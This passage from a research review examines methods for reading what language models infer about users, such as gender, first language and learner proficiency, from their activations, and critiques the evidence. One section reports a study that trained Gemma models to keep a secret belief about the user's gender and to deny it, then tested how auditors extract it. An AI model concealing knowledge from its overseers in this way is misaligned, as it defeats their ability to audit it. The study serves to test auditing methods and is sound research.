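Comfort also depended on who would use the information. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.75 for the company running the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for other companies' tools that act on the user's behalf. Seven participants in the dashboard study had privacy concerns, some of whom mentioned targeted advertising. A probe makes such uses easier because it turns hints spread across a conversation into a label that a company can store or sell.

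Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that OpenAI automatically moves users it detects as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with restrictions such as a ban on romantic language. Whatever method produces the label, a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 5% of users are minors and a classifier correctly labels 98% of minors and 98% of adults. About 28% of the people it flags as minors would then be adults. If its accuracy fell to 90% for both groups on real conversations, adults would make up about 68% of those flagged, and the classifier would miss a tenth of the minors.

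## What models infer about users who do not describe themselves

If a woman asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and the model infers that she is a man, a method that reads "male" from the activations has correctly detected the model's inference, even though the user is a woman. The dashboard study could not distinguish detecting the model's inference from detecting the user's actual gender, because its labels recorded the gender that researchers had assigned to a role-played user.

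A method's accuracy on users' real attributes doesn't show how well it reads what the model inferred. If a model guesses the gender of 100 real users and gets 60 right, a perfect readout of its guesses would also match only 60 of the users' real genders. A probe trained on the real genders might match 75 by picking up cues that don't affect the model's guess, but it could then agree with the model's guesses for at most 85 users. The readout that scores 60 is therefore better for finding out what the model inferred.

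### Reading a belief from the model's answers

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, define a model's "revealed belief" by how it behaves. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, an answer in euros suggests that the model has placed the user in France. To measure such a belief, the researchers, who work at the research organisation Transluce, add a question to the conversation and sample several answers. GPT-4.1-mini then chooses which value of the attribute each answer assumed, from a list that includes "none of the above". It does this several times with the options in different orders, and the revealed belief is

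p(a) = average probability that the judge chooses value a

over all answers and orderings.

They used this measure to build training data for a decoder:

1. They listed 80 attributes, such as gender, marital status and exercise frequency, with between 3 and 20 values each.
2. For each value, they generated system prompts that reveal it, for example by noting that the user exercises a few times a month.
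3. For each attribute, they generated questions whose answers should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day.
4. They kept a pair of system prompt and question only if the most probable value was the intended one and p(a) exceeded p₀(a) + 0.01, where p₀ is the same probability without the system prompt.

The comparison with p₀ matters because models have default assumptions. Without information about the user's country, for example, the model tends to assume the United States. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed, so the model's answer usually did not clearly reflect the attribute even when the system prompt revealed it, although some of the generated questions were probably poor.

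The decoder works much like an activation oracle and answers questions about what the model believes. It receives activations only from the user's message, not from the system prompt. Choi and colleagues left six attributes out of the training data for testing, including gender, age group and religion.

### From invented users to real ones

The easier of two further tests used stereotyped self-descriptions, such as a remark about needing kimchi stew to start the day. Simply asking the model about the user often worked well on this test, and a decoder trained on an older, more general dataset was almost perfect.

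The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots whose participants had described themselves in a survey. The researchers asked the model to write a Wikipedia information box and an obituary for each user. They kept a conversation only if both texts implied the same gender, which they took as the model's revealed belief. The decoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama matched participants' real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on participants' real genders did. Choi and colleagues say researchers commonly train probes on real attributes to find out what a model believes, and this result suggests that such probes can miss the model's beliefs.

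The comparison with the probe was not quite fair, because the decoder read the user's entire last message while the probe read only the five tokens that mark the start of the reply. The researchers also did not test how well the participants' words alone would predict gender or belief. Garg found that such a baseline could account for the dashboard probes' accuracy, and the scores here are much lower.

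The belief a model reveals about a user also depends on the request used to elicit it. When the researchers asked for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests without a strong bias, and those worked only for gender and only in the smaller model. Even these requests require the model to choose a gender, whereas a request for help with a spreadsheet does not. The 73% therefore measures agreement with the gender the model writes into a biography, and the model may not have inferred any gender during the conversation.

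For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers had to use the participants' real gender as the label. The decoder scored 0.47, compared with 0.26 for asking the model an open question and 0.06 for asking it a multiple-choice question. But since nearly everyone in such a survey is a man or a woman, always guessing the more common gender would probably have done at least as well as the decoder.

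One likely problem is that the decoder learned from system prompts that describe the user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on explicit statements or stereotyped cues did not recover what a model inferred from natural conversation. The decoder may have the same weakness. It could also reconstruct the system prompt from the activations and answer from that, which is the text inversion that Bauer and colleagues describe.

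### Changing the belief

If the decoder reads the belief that affects the model's answers, adjusting the model's activations to change the decoder's reading should also change those answers. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's reading changed, for instance from "female" to "male". With a decoder that read a single middle layer, the model's behaviour changed much less than the reading did. With a decoder that read every layer, the behaviour usually changed too. The two decoders had been about equally accurate at reading attributes, so this difference could not have been predicted from their accuracy.

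In a second intervention, which did not rely on the decoder, the researchers used a circuit-finding method to identify neurons in Llama that influence which country it assumes: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened the France neurons while the model read a self-description from another country, both the model's answer and the decoder's reading moved towards France. The decoder was not trained on such changes, so this is good evidence that it responds to something the model uses. However, the test was close to a toy task because it used stereotyped descriptions and an answer that names the country.

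In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made the decoder's answers easier to check. An encoder that doesn't see the question reduces each token's activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and the decoder has to answer from those concepts alone. With enough training, this decoder matched the ordinary one on gender and age, neither of which was in its question-and-answer training. In one example, the system prompt mentioned "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The active concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. An auditor can at least see that concepts for male names were active when the decoder answered "male".

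### User traits in unprompted descriptions

All these decoders answer questions, so someone has to think of the attribute first, whereas a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked NLA training with a test of user traits, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the context. The test's labels therefore record what the text implies, which may differ from what the model had concluded about the user.

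Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used facts about real writers instead. They took English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and posts by bloggers in three age groups. They randomly chose four to eight of Qwen3-8B's activations on each document and had an NLA describe them. They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify the writer's native language or age group, either from the document or from the descriptions.

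Across 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. Bazzani and Mossing take this as a sign that the activations contain knowledge that the model can't report when asked. But the NLA's verbalizer is also a trained copy of Qwen, so it may have drawn some of these conclusions itself. The descriptions might also help by plainly stating a clue that is easy to miss in the document, such as a reference to the writer's country.

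Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the document alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. The blogger's age was harder for every method to infer. Changes to the NLA's design improved most of the scores, but neither they nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the score for age. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. The labels are the writers' real ages, so the score also can't show whether the model had formed a consistent but mistaken impression of them.

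### An English prompt answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages seem to have made mistaken assumptions about their users. One prompt about suicide and self-harm mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word does not seem to explain the reply. According to the descriptions, the model had inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user was probably a non-native speaker of English whose first language was "really" Russian.

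The other four transcripts, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, showed the same early references to the language of the reply. The NLA rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so it was not just naming languages at random.

These references often came before any plausible cue in the prompt, so the researchers suspected the training data, where they later found the translated prompts with untranslated replies. In such an example, the person had written the original prompt in Russian, and a model can use faint traces of translation in the English version to predict the language of the reply. Training would then reward the model for checking for signs of a hidden first language, and it would do the same with people who had simply written in English.

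The researchers never established the users' first languages, but their finding didn't depend on knowing them. The model had inferred a first language without good support in the prompt, and this led it to reply in a language the user might not be able to read. Had the researchers trained and scored a probe on users' real first languages, they would have counted a reading of "Russian" for an English speaker as the probe's error. Here the reading matched what the model did next, and the training data offered an explanation.

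It is less certain that the model's belief was about the user. The researchers counted the names of languages, which would also appear if the model had only planned to write in Russian. The idea that the user is "really" Russian comes from the wording of the descriptions, and NLAs often confabulate. The researchers could test this idea by editing the user's supposed first language out of a description and steering the model with the difference, as they did when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in another description.

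An activation oracle would have helped little here, because someone would first have had to suspect that the model had inferred the user was Russian to know to ask about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to this explanation.

### Writing style and signed names

A model can also respond to how people write without forming any belief about who they are. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One had more features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", while the other was more direct and used "I" instead of "we". Raters checked 60 of the rewritten requests, and for 57 of them, most raters agreed that the rewrite still asked for the same thing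 as the original.

Four models tended to answer requests in the first style in plainer language, especially in emails and job applications. GPT-4's answers were also less formal. The models were not simply copying the user's style, because no measure of a request's complexity explained more than about a third of the variation in the same measure of the response. Requests in the first style were also far more polite, but responses to the two styles were equally polite.

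Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common first names, half of them women's and half men's. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of the response's complexity or on its use of features such as hedges, while the effect of style was about as large as before. They also trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

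| What the probe predicts | Best accuracy | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the request | 0.988 | Plainer or more complex |
| Style, women's names only | 0.978 | |
| Style, men's names only | 0.976 | |
| Gender of the signed name | 0.717 | None found |

*Figures from Van Koevering and Field. Chance is 0.5.*

A probe recovers the gender of the name well above chance, so it is encoded, but changing it made no measurable difference to the responses. Because probes can read both properties, only changing the prompt could show which one affected the responses. One weakness is that the test of names used GPT-4 while the probes used Llama, so nobody has shown both results in the same model.

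Neither accuracy is a good measure of how much the model infers about the user. The prompt contains one of only 20 names, so looking up the name in a list would identify the gender every time. The probe probably did worse because it used the average activation over the whole prompt, which a single name barely affects. For style, GPT-4 had added or removed particular words throughout the request, and a classifier that counts those words would probably also do very well.

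Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender, because both probes did best at the same layer. But they also describe the two representations as largely independent, and one layer can represent many things. If the model inferred a user's gender from hesitant wording and adjusted its answer accordingly, one would expect a woman's name to affect the answer too. A simpler explanation is that a tentative, conversational request gets a less formal answer, whoever wrote it.

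They also tried to find where in Llama the style has its effect by replacing the activations at one layer with those from the other version of the request. Replacing activations in the early layers changed the output most. This result adds little, because replacing all the activations at the start of the network is much the same as replacing the prompt. Steering along the style probe's direction made the model hedge more, but only within a narrow range of strengths, above which its text became incoherent.

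The difference in treatment still matters. The model may write plainer job applications for people who hedge, and women may well be overrepresented among people who do. A dashboard that displayed the model's belief about gender could fail to show the problem at all.

### Models trained to know and deny a user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to hold a known belief about the user's gender, so that they could test whether a method can find it. They trained one version on 500 questions with answers suited to a woman, and another on answers suited to a man. When a user asks how much iron to take each day, for instance, the first version recommends 18 milligrams and the second 8. Further examples taught both versions to say that they could not determine the user's gender. The researchers mixed in ten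 times as much unrelated chat to reduce the traces that narrow training leaves in the activations.

The researchers checked the result with 400 questions that each had one right answer for a woman and another for a man. The trained models did about as well as the original Gemma did when it was told the user's gender. Without that information, the original Gemma scored close to chance.

A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then acted as an auditor and had to guess the user's gender. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one method:

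| What the auditor received | Questions about gender | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50% | 52% |
| Tokens from the logit lens | 66% | 68% |
| Descriptions of active SAE features | 87% | 85% |
| A reply that the researchers had started | 95% | – |
| A user's message completed by the model | 98% | – |

*Share of correct guesses. Figures from Cywiński and colleagues.*

Neither of the two best methods used activations. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In the other, they had the model continue the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret had less effect. The SAE descriptions were nearly as good. On everyday questions, descriptions from the trained model raised the auditor's score, while those from the original Gemma left it at 50%.

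A planted belief is much easier to find than one that forms naturally. Hundreds of examples trained each of these models to assume the same gender for every user, so it doesn't have to infer anything from the conversation. The auditor also knew the secret was the user's gender and had only two options to choose from. In a real conversation, the model's impression of the user may be uncertain, depend on hints in several messages, or change. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise more naturally to be spread more widely through the activations. They also note that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations at that point may contain no sign of it. A model that infers a user's gender only when its answer depends on it would pose the same problem.

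The studies thus count different things as the right answer:

| Evidence | What counts as the right answer | Whose belief or attribute it is |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on PRISM, 61% | The gender reported in a survey | The user's attribute |
| Decoder on PRISM, 73% | The gender in a generated biography | The model's belief |
| NLA descriptions of essays and blogs | The writer's native language or age | The writer's attribute |
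| Replies in the wrong language | The language the model went on to use | The model's belief, or its plan for the reply |
| Rewritten requests | The style GPT-4 was told to use | The experimenters' label |
| Secret gender | The gender used in training | A belief planted by the experimenters |

Only the PRISM test compares a method's results with both the user's attribute and the model's belief in real conversations, and it covers one attribute in one model with 8 billion parameters.

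## Language proficiency and student knowledge: can a model's activations reveal a learner?

Researchers can check a probe for gender against survey answers, since most users can state their gender, but few learners could state their exact level of English or how well they have mastered fractions. Probes for language proficiency have been tested on a fairly large scale, with disappointing results. Researchers have hardly begun to look for a student's knowledge of a subject.

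### Predicting proficiency from essays

The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) is a well-known scale for language learners, with six levels from A1 for beginners to C2. According to *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025), it emphasises social and communicative ability, whereas earlier approaches focused on grammar.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (April 2026) tested whether probes could predict these levels. They gave seven embedding models, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, 6,049 essays and an instruction to assess each essay's CEFR level. The essays came from nine corpora (collections of texts) in Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. An embedding model turns a text into a single list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings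 get similar lists. It doesn't hold conversations, so the results apply only indirectly to a chatbot that tutors.

The researchers trained five types of probe on every fifth layer. Linear regression assumes that the levels are evenly spaced along one direction. Ordinal regression also uses one direction but lets the gaps between levels differ, and logistic regression gives each level its own direction. Two small neural networks allowed for more complicated arrangements. As a baseline, the researchers trained a standard predictor on only the essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

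Their main score was quadratic weighted kappa, which suits ordered levels because it penalises large mistakes much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error with the predictions shuffled)

Errors are measured in levels, so predicting A2 for a B2 essay is an error of 2. A κ of 1 means every prediction is correct, and a κ of 0 means the predictions are no better than if they were shuffled among the essays. Suppose four essays have the levels A1, A2, B1 and B2. A probe that gets the first three right and puts the last at B1 has an average squared error of 0.25. Shuffling its predictions would give an average of 2, so κ is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88. If the probe puts the last essay at A1 instead, its average squared error is 2.25, shuffling would give 2.5, and κ is 0.10.

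| Test essays | Three surface features | Average probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same corpora as the training essays | 0.446 | 0.587 | 0.141 |
| From a corpus held out of training | 0.336 | 0.379 | 0.043 |

*Quadratic weighted kappa. Figures from Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan.*

Probes on the activations clearly outperformed the three surface features on familiar corpora, but lost most of that advantage on a new corpus. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The best score on familiar corpora, 0.740, came from an 8-billion-parameter model, but the best on held-out corpora, 0.520, came from a linear probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Both scores are for the best layer, so they somewhat overstate performance. In the held-out tests, the best model and the best type of probe also changed from layer to layer, so a developer could not have known which to choose.

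Some of the fall in κ may occur because a single corpus often covers fewer levels than the whole collection, and the same mistake lowers κ more when the range is narrow. If two essays are at A2 and two at B1, a probe that rates one B1 essay as A2 gets a κ of 0.50. The same one-level mistake lowered κ much less in the earlier example. But the narrow range also lowers the baseline's κ, so the probes' shrinking lead over the baseline is better evidence of failure than the drop in their own score.

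Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned the peculiarities of each corpus. For example, only 2 of the 806 Italian essays were above B1, so a probe that detects Italian can rule out the higher levels. In one English corpus, all 488 writers were French speakers answering the same question, and only one was below B1.

The corpora also defined proficiency levels differently. For the Arabic essays, the level was the rounded average of three raters' judgements. In one Portuguese corpus, it was the level of the course the student was taking, and in the corpus of English essays by French speakers, it came from 37 judges who compared essays in pairs. Holding out a corpus therefore changes the topic, task, students and rating method together, and often the language as well. The experiment shows that the probes don't transfer, but not which of these differences is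 responsible.

At least one study has tested a chat model. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) trained a neural classifier on the final-layer activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only for German. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan say their own findings call into question the results of this study and others, because the classifier was tested only on data like its training data.

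### Why essay scores transfer better

Probes for essay quality have done better on new assignments. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used eight sets of school essays, each written for a different assignment. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head, 1,024 of them in Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained each probe on seven assignments and used it to predict scores for the eighth. The average κ was 0.654 for Qwen3-8B and 0.652 for Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier scoring system. Nonlinear probes did worse, at 0.554 and 0.587 respectively.

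These scores are too high, though, because Chi and colleagues chose the best head by its performance on the test essays. With 1,024 heads to choose from, some will do well partly by luck. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't claim their method beats the earlier systems.

The researchers also gave the model the assignment and asked it to evaluate a quality of the essay, such as organisation. When they gave it only the essay, κ for Llama fell to 0.527. This lower figure is more relevant to tutoring, because a student who asks a question about a pasted paragraph isn't asking for a grade.

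Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan point out that all the school essays came from similar groups of American students, which probably explains the contrast with the proficiency probes. A new assignment changed the topic and sometimes the type of essay, but not the language or the kind of student. Even a perfectly accurate essay score would describe only one piece of writing, which may be well below what the student can do.

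### How much one answer can reveal

Tutoring software has estimated students' knowledge since the 1990s with a family of methods called knowledge tracing. The oldest, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and updates the probability of mastery after each answer. It uses four parameters for each skill, which *StudentSim* (2026) lists as prior, learn, slip and guess. The prior is the probability of mastery, P, before the first answer. Slip (s) is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway, and guess (g) is the chance that one who hasn't answers correctly. Bayes' rule then gives

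P after a correct answer = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

P after a wrong answer = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

Finally, the method accounts for learning between questions by adding (1 − P) × t to P, where P is the updated probability and t is the learn parameter.

Suppose the prior is 0.5, slip is 0.1 and guess is 0.2. Before we account for learning, a correct answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11. If 50 of 100 such students have mastered the skill, on average 5 of them will slip and 10 of the other 50 will guess correctly. With only this one answer to go on, neither a person nor a probe can misjudge fewer than 15 of the 100 on average, however good the model is.

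The simple rule "a correct answer means mastery" is also right for 85 of the 100 students, so the baseline already matches the best possible accuracy. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore show only that the model's activations encode whether the answer was correct. If students learn nothing between questions, the best possible judge's error rate falls from 15% after one answer to 6.6% after three and 3.3% after five. A written explanation might help more than extra answers, since a student who guessed will usually struggle to explain why the answer is right.

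Researchers can't observe mastery directly, so they usually score knowledge tracing by how well it predicts the student's next answer. The maximum accuracy on this task is even lower. With the same slip and guess rates, someone who knew for certain which students had mastered the skill would predict 85% of their next answers correctly, and someone who had seen only one earlier answer would predict 75%.

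### Language models against knowledge tracing

Deep knowledge tracing, which dates from 2015, replaces these formulas with a recurrent neural network. The network reads a student's answers in order and updates a list of numbers after each one. In the version that Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, built, each answer enters as a single code:

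x = s + yK

Here s is the skill's number (no longer the slip), y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K is the number of skills. With 149 skills, a wrong answer on skill 12 has the code 12, and a correct one 161. The network then uses its 128 numbers to calculate the probability of a correct answer on each skill.

In December 2025 Hooshyar and colleagues compared this network with Llama 3 8B on records from ASSISTments, an American platform for school mathematics. They tested both on 724 students who were not in the training data.

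| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Wrong answers predicted | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 75% | 64% | 51 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.69 | 64% | 20% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 72% | 64% | 198 hours |

*Figures from Hooshyar and colleagues.*

About 59% of the students' answers were correct, so the prompted model was only five points better than predicting "correct" every time. It also missed four out of five wrong answers, so a tutor that relied on it would overlook many of the students who most needed help. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) found that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, also predicted "correct" too often. It identified 85.4% of correct answers but only 12.6% of wrong ones, even though it was given the questions and the students' earlier responses.

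Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether each estimate of mastery moved in the right direction, up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one. It moved the wrong way 50% of the time for the prompted model, 45% for the fine-tuned one and 41% for deep knowledge tracing. The last figure is not much better than a coin toss, though they present it as a strength. The measure is also questionable, because students can learn from their mistakes. For example, with a prior of 0.10, the same slip and guess as before, and a learn parameter of 0.20, Bayesian knowledge tracing raises the probability of mastery to 0.21 after a wrong answer.

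The comparison put Llama at a disadvantage, because it was given skill names and question ID numbers but not the questions themselves. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) included the full questions, using data from the mathematics platform Eedi, where three of the four researchers work. Three knowledge tracing models were 72% to 73% accurate. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored between 59% and 67%, and a baseline that ignored the individual student scored 66.5%. A fine-tuned Llama model with only 1 billion parameters reached 71%.

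Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) got a better result by fine-tuning, also on Eedi data, in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*. They wrote out each student's history as text, including the questions, and trained Llama 3.2 models to predict only the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". These models outperformed deep knowledge tracing and its successors, and were much better at making predictions for new students and questions. Language models can therefore do this task well, but apparently only after training on students' records. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, which might do better from a prompt alone.

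All of them scored what the models wrote or the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. A model's activations could contain a better estimate of the student's knowledge than its answers do, as can happen with hidden beliefs about gender.

### The search for mastery and misconceptions in activations

Very few studies have looked for such an estimate. The most direct, *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, November 2026), probed six open models for mathematical misconceptions. It used multiple-choice questions from Eedi, in which experts have labelled many wrong options with the misconception that leads to them. In one question, students have to solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, and the label for the wrong option "2 ≤ n" is that the student uses the same operation instead of the inverse.

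Only 23 misconceptions had at least 15 examples, which left 565 wrong answer options. Linear probes picked the right misconception 41% to 47% of the time from a model's activations on the question and one wrong option, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common misconception. The test questions covered topics absent from the training data, so the probes had learned more than a list of topics.

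The probes did almost as well, at 40% to 45%, on activations from the question alone. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that models may anticipate the errors a question is likely to cause. But the wording of a question may be enough to narrow down the likely errors, and the researchers didn't train a classifier on the words to find out. They also didn't test whether the models use the information.

Even if models anticipate typical errors, this doesn't show that they can detect a particular student's misconception. The experiment's labels are attached to the wrong options, and it includes no student work. A tutor needs to know whether its student has the misconception, which it can't learn from the question. Suitable data is scarce. The researchers considered another dataset that records which concepts individual students lacked, but it contains only 463 responses from six students.

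Misconceptions are also hard to find from a student's answers. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) gave three language models a simulated student's answers to 50 questions and asked for a summary of what the student knew. All three correctly described the skills the student had mastered, but OpenAI's o1 found only one of the four misconceptions and the other two models found none.

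Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closer to measuring a model's impression of a user. They computed an "expertise" direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences typical of a beginner from the average for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". Steering three models towards this direction generally made their answers harder to read. In a separate hiring task, steering Gemma-2-2B towards it raised the share of candidates the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away lowered the share to 24.8%. This is reasonable evidence that the direction affects judgements of competence. But the users in the prompts described themselves, and nobody has shown that the direction also responds to the quality of a student's work.

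Other researchers have steered how the tutoring model teaches rather than its estimate of the student. Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, learned directions for seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint, asking for an explanation or stating the answer. In a trial with 30 teachers, 73.3% preferred a conversation they had steered to an unsteered one. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, learned a direction from 21 human tutors' conversations with students and used it to imitate the tutors' individual styles. Someone still has to decide when a student needs a hint. No published study appears to have read a tutoring model's estimate of a real student's mastery from its activations, changed that estimate, and checked whether the teaching changed.

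Some tutors' activations may contain little information about the learner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that only 20 explicitly modelled what the learner knew. Of these, 14 used the result to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine studies modelled the learner's knowledge, used that model in a teaching strategy, and measured an outcome.

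Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Borchers and Shou gave three language models 75 real tutoring situations and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the hints a student had received. The models' responses changed reliably only when the student's wrong steps were missing. A model that responds to the latest mistake may not need a lasting estimate of what the student knows.

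### What a valid measure would need

Before a probe can measure proficiency, researchers have to agree on what its output should match. Several raters could grade every essay on the same scale, and their agreement with one another would show how well a probe could be expected to do. Measuring mastery also requires a sensible list of skills. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that a list which is wrong or too coarse produces estimates that are consistent with each other but useless for teaching. A single mastery score for "fractions", for example, would not describe a student who can add fractions but not divide them.

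A good measure should also give similar readings for two essays that a learner writes in the same week, and higher readings after a term of successful study. None of the probe studies followed learners over time. Conversations are harder to measure because the tutor's language can also change. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan note that models told to write for a particular CEFR level tend to drift towards the middle of the scale. A probe applied to the whole conversation could register this drift as a change in the learner.

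Finally, the errors should not fall mainly on particular groups. In the final layer of one model, the proficiency probes transferred worst to Estonian and Arabic, the study's only non-Indo-European languages. Two languages are too few to establish a pattern, and the Arabic corpus had only 209 essays.

The expertise direction has a similar problem. Fuentes and Mueller found that Gemma-2-2B's scores were higher for users who described themselves as White or Black than for those who said they were Hispanic or Asian, although the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race. Some of these differences may not be statistically significant. If they are real, a dashboard displaying the score would present some users as less competent than others with the same knowledge, even when the model answered them all alike. Average accuracy would not reveal this, so researchers need to compare scores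 across groups for learners of equal ability.
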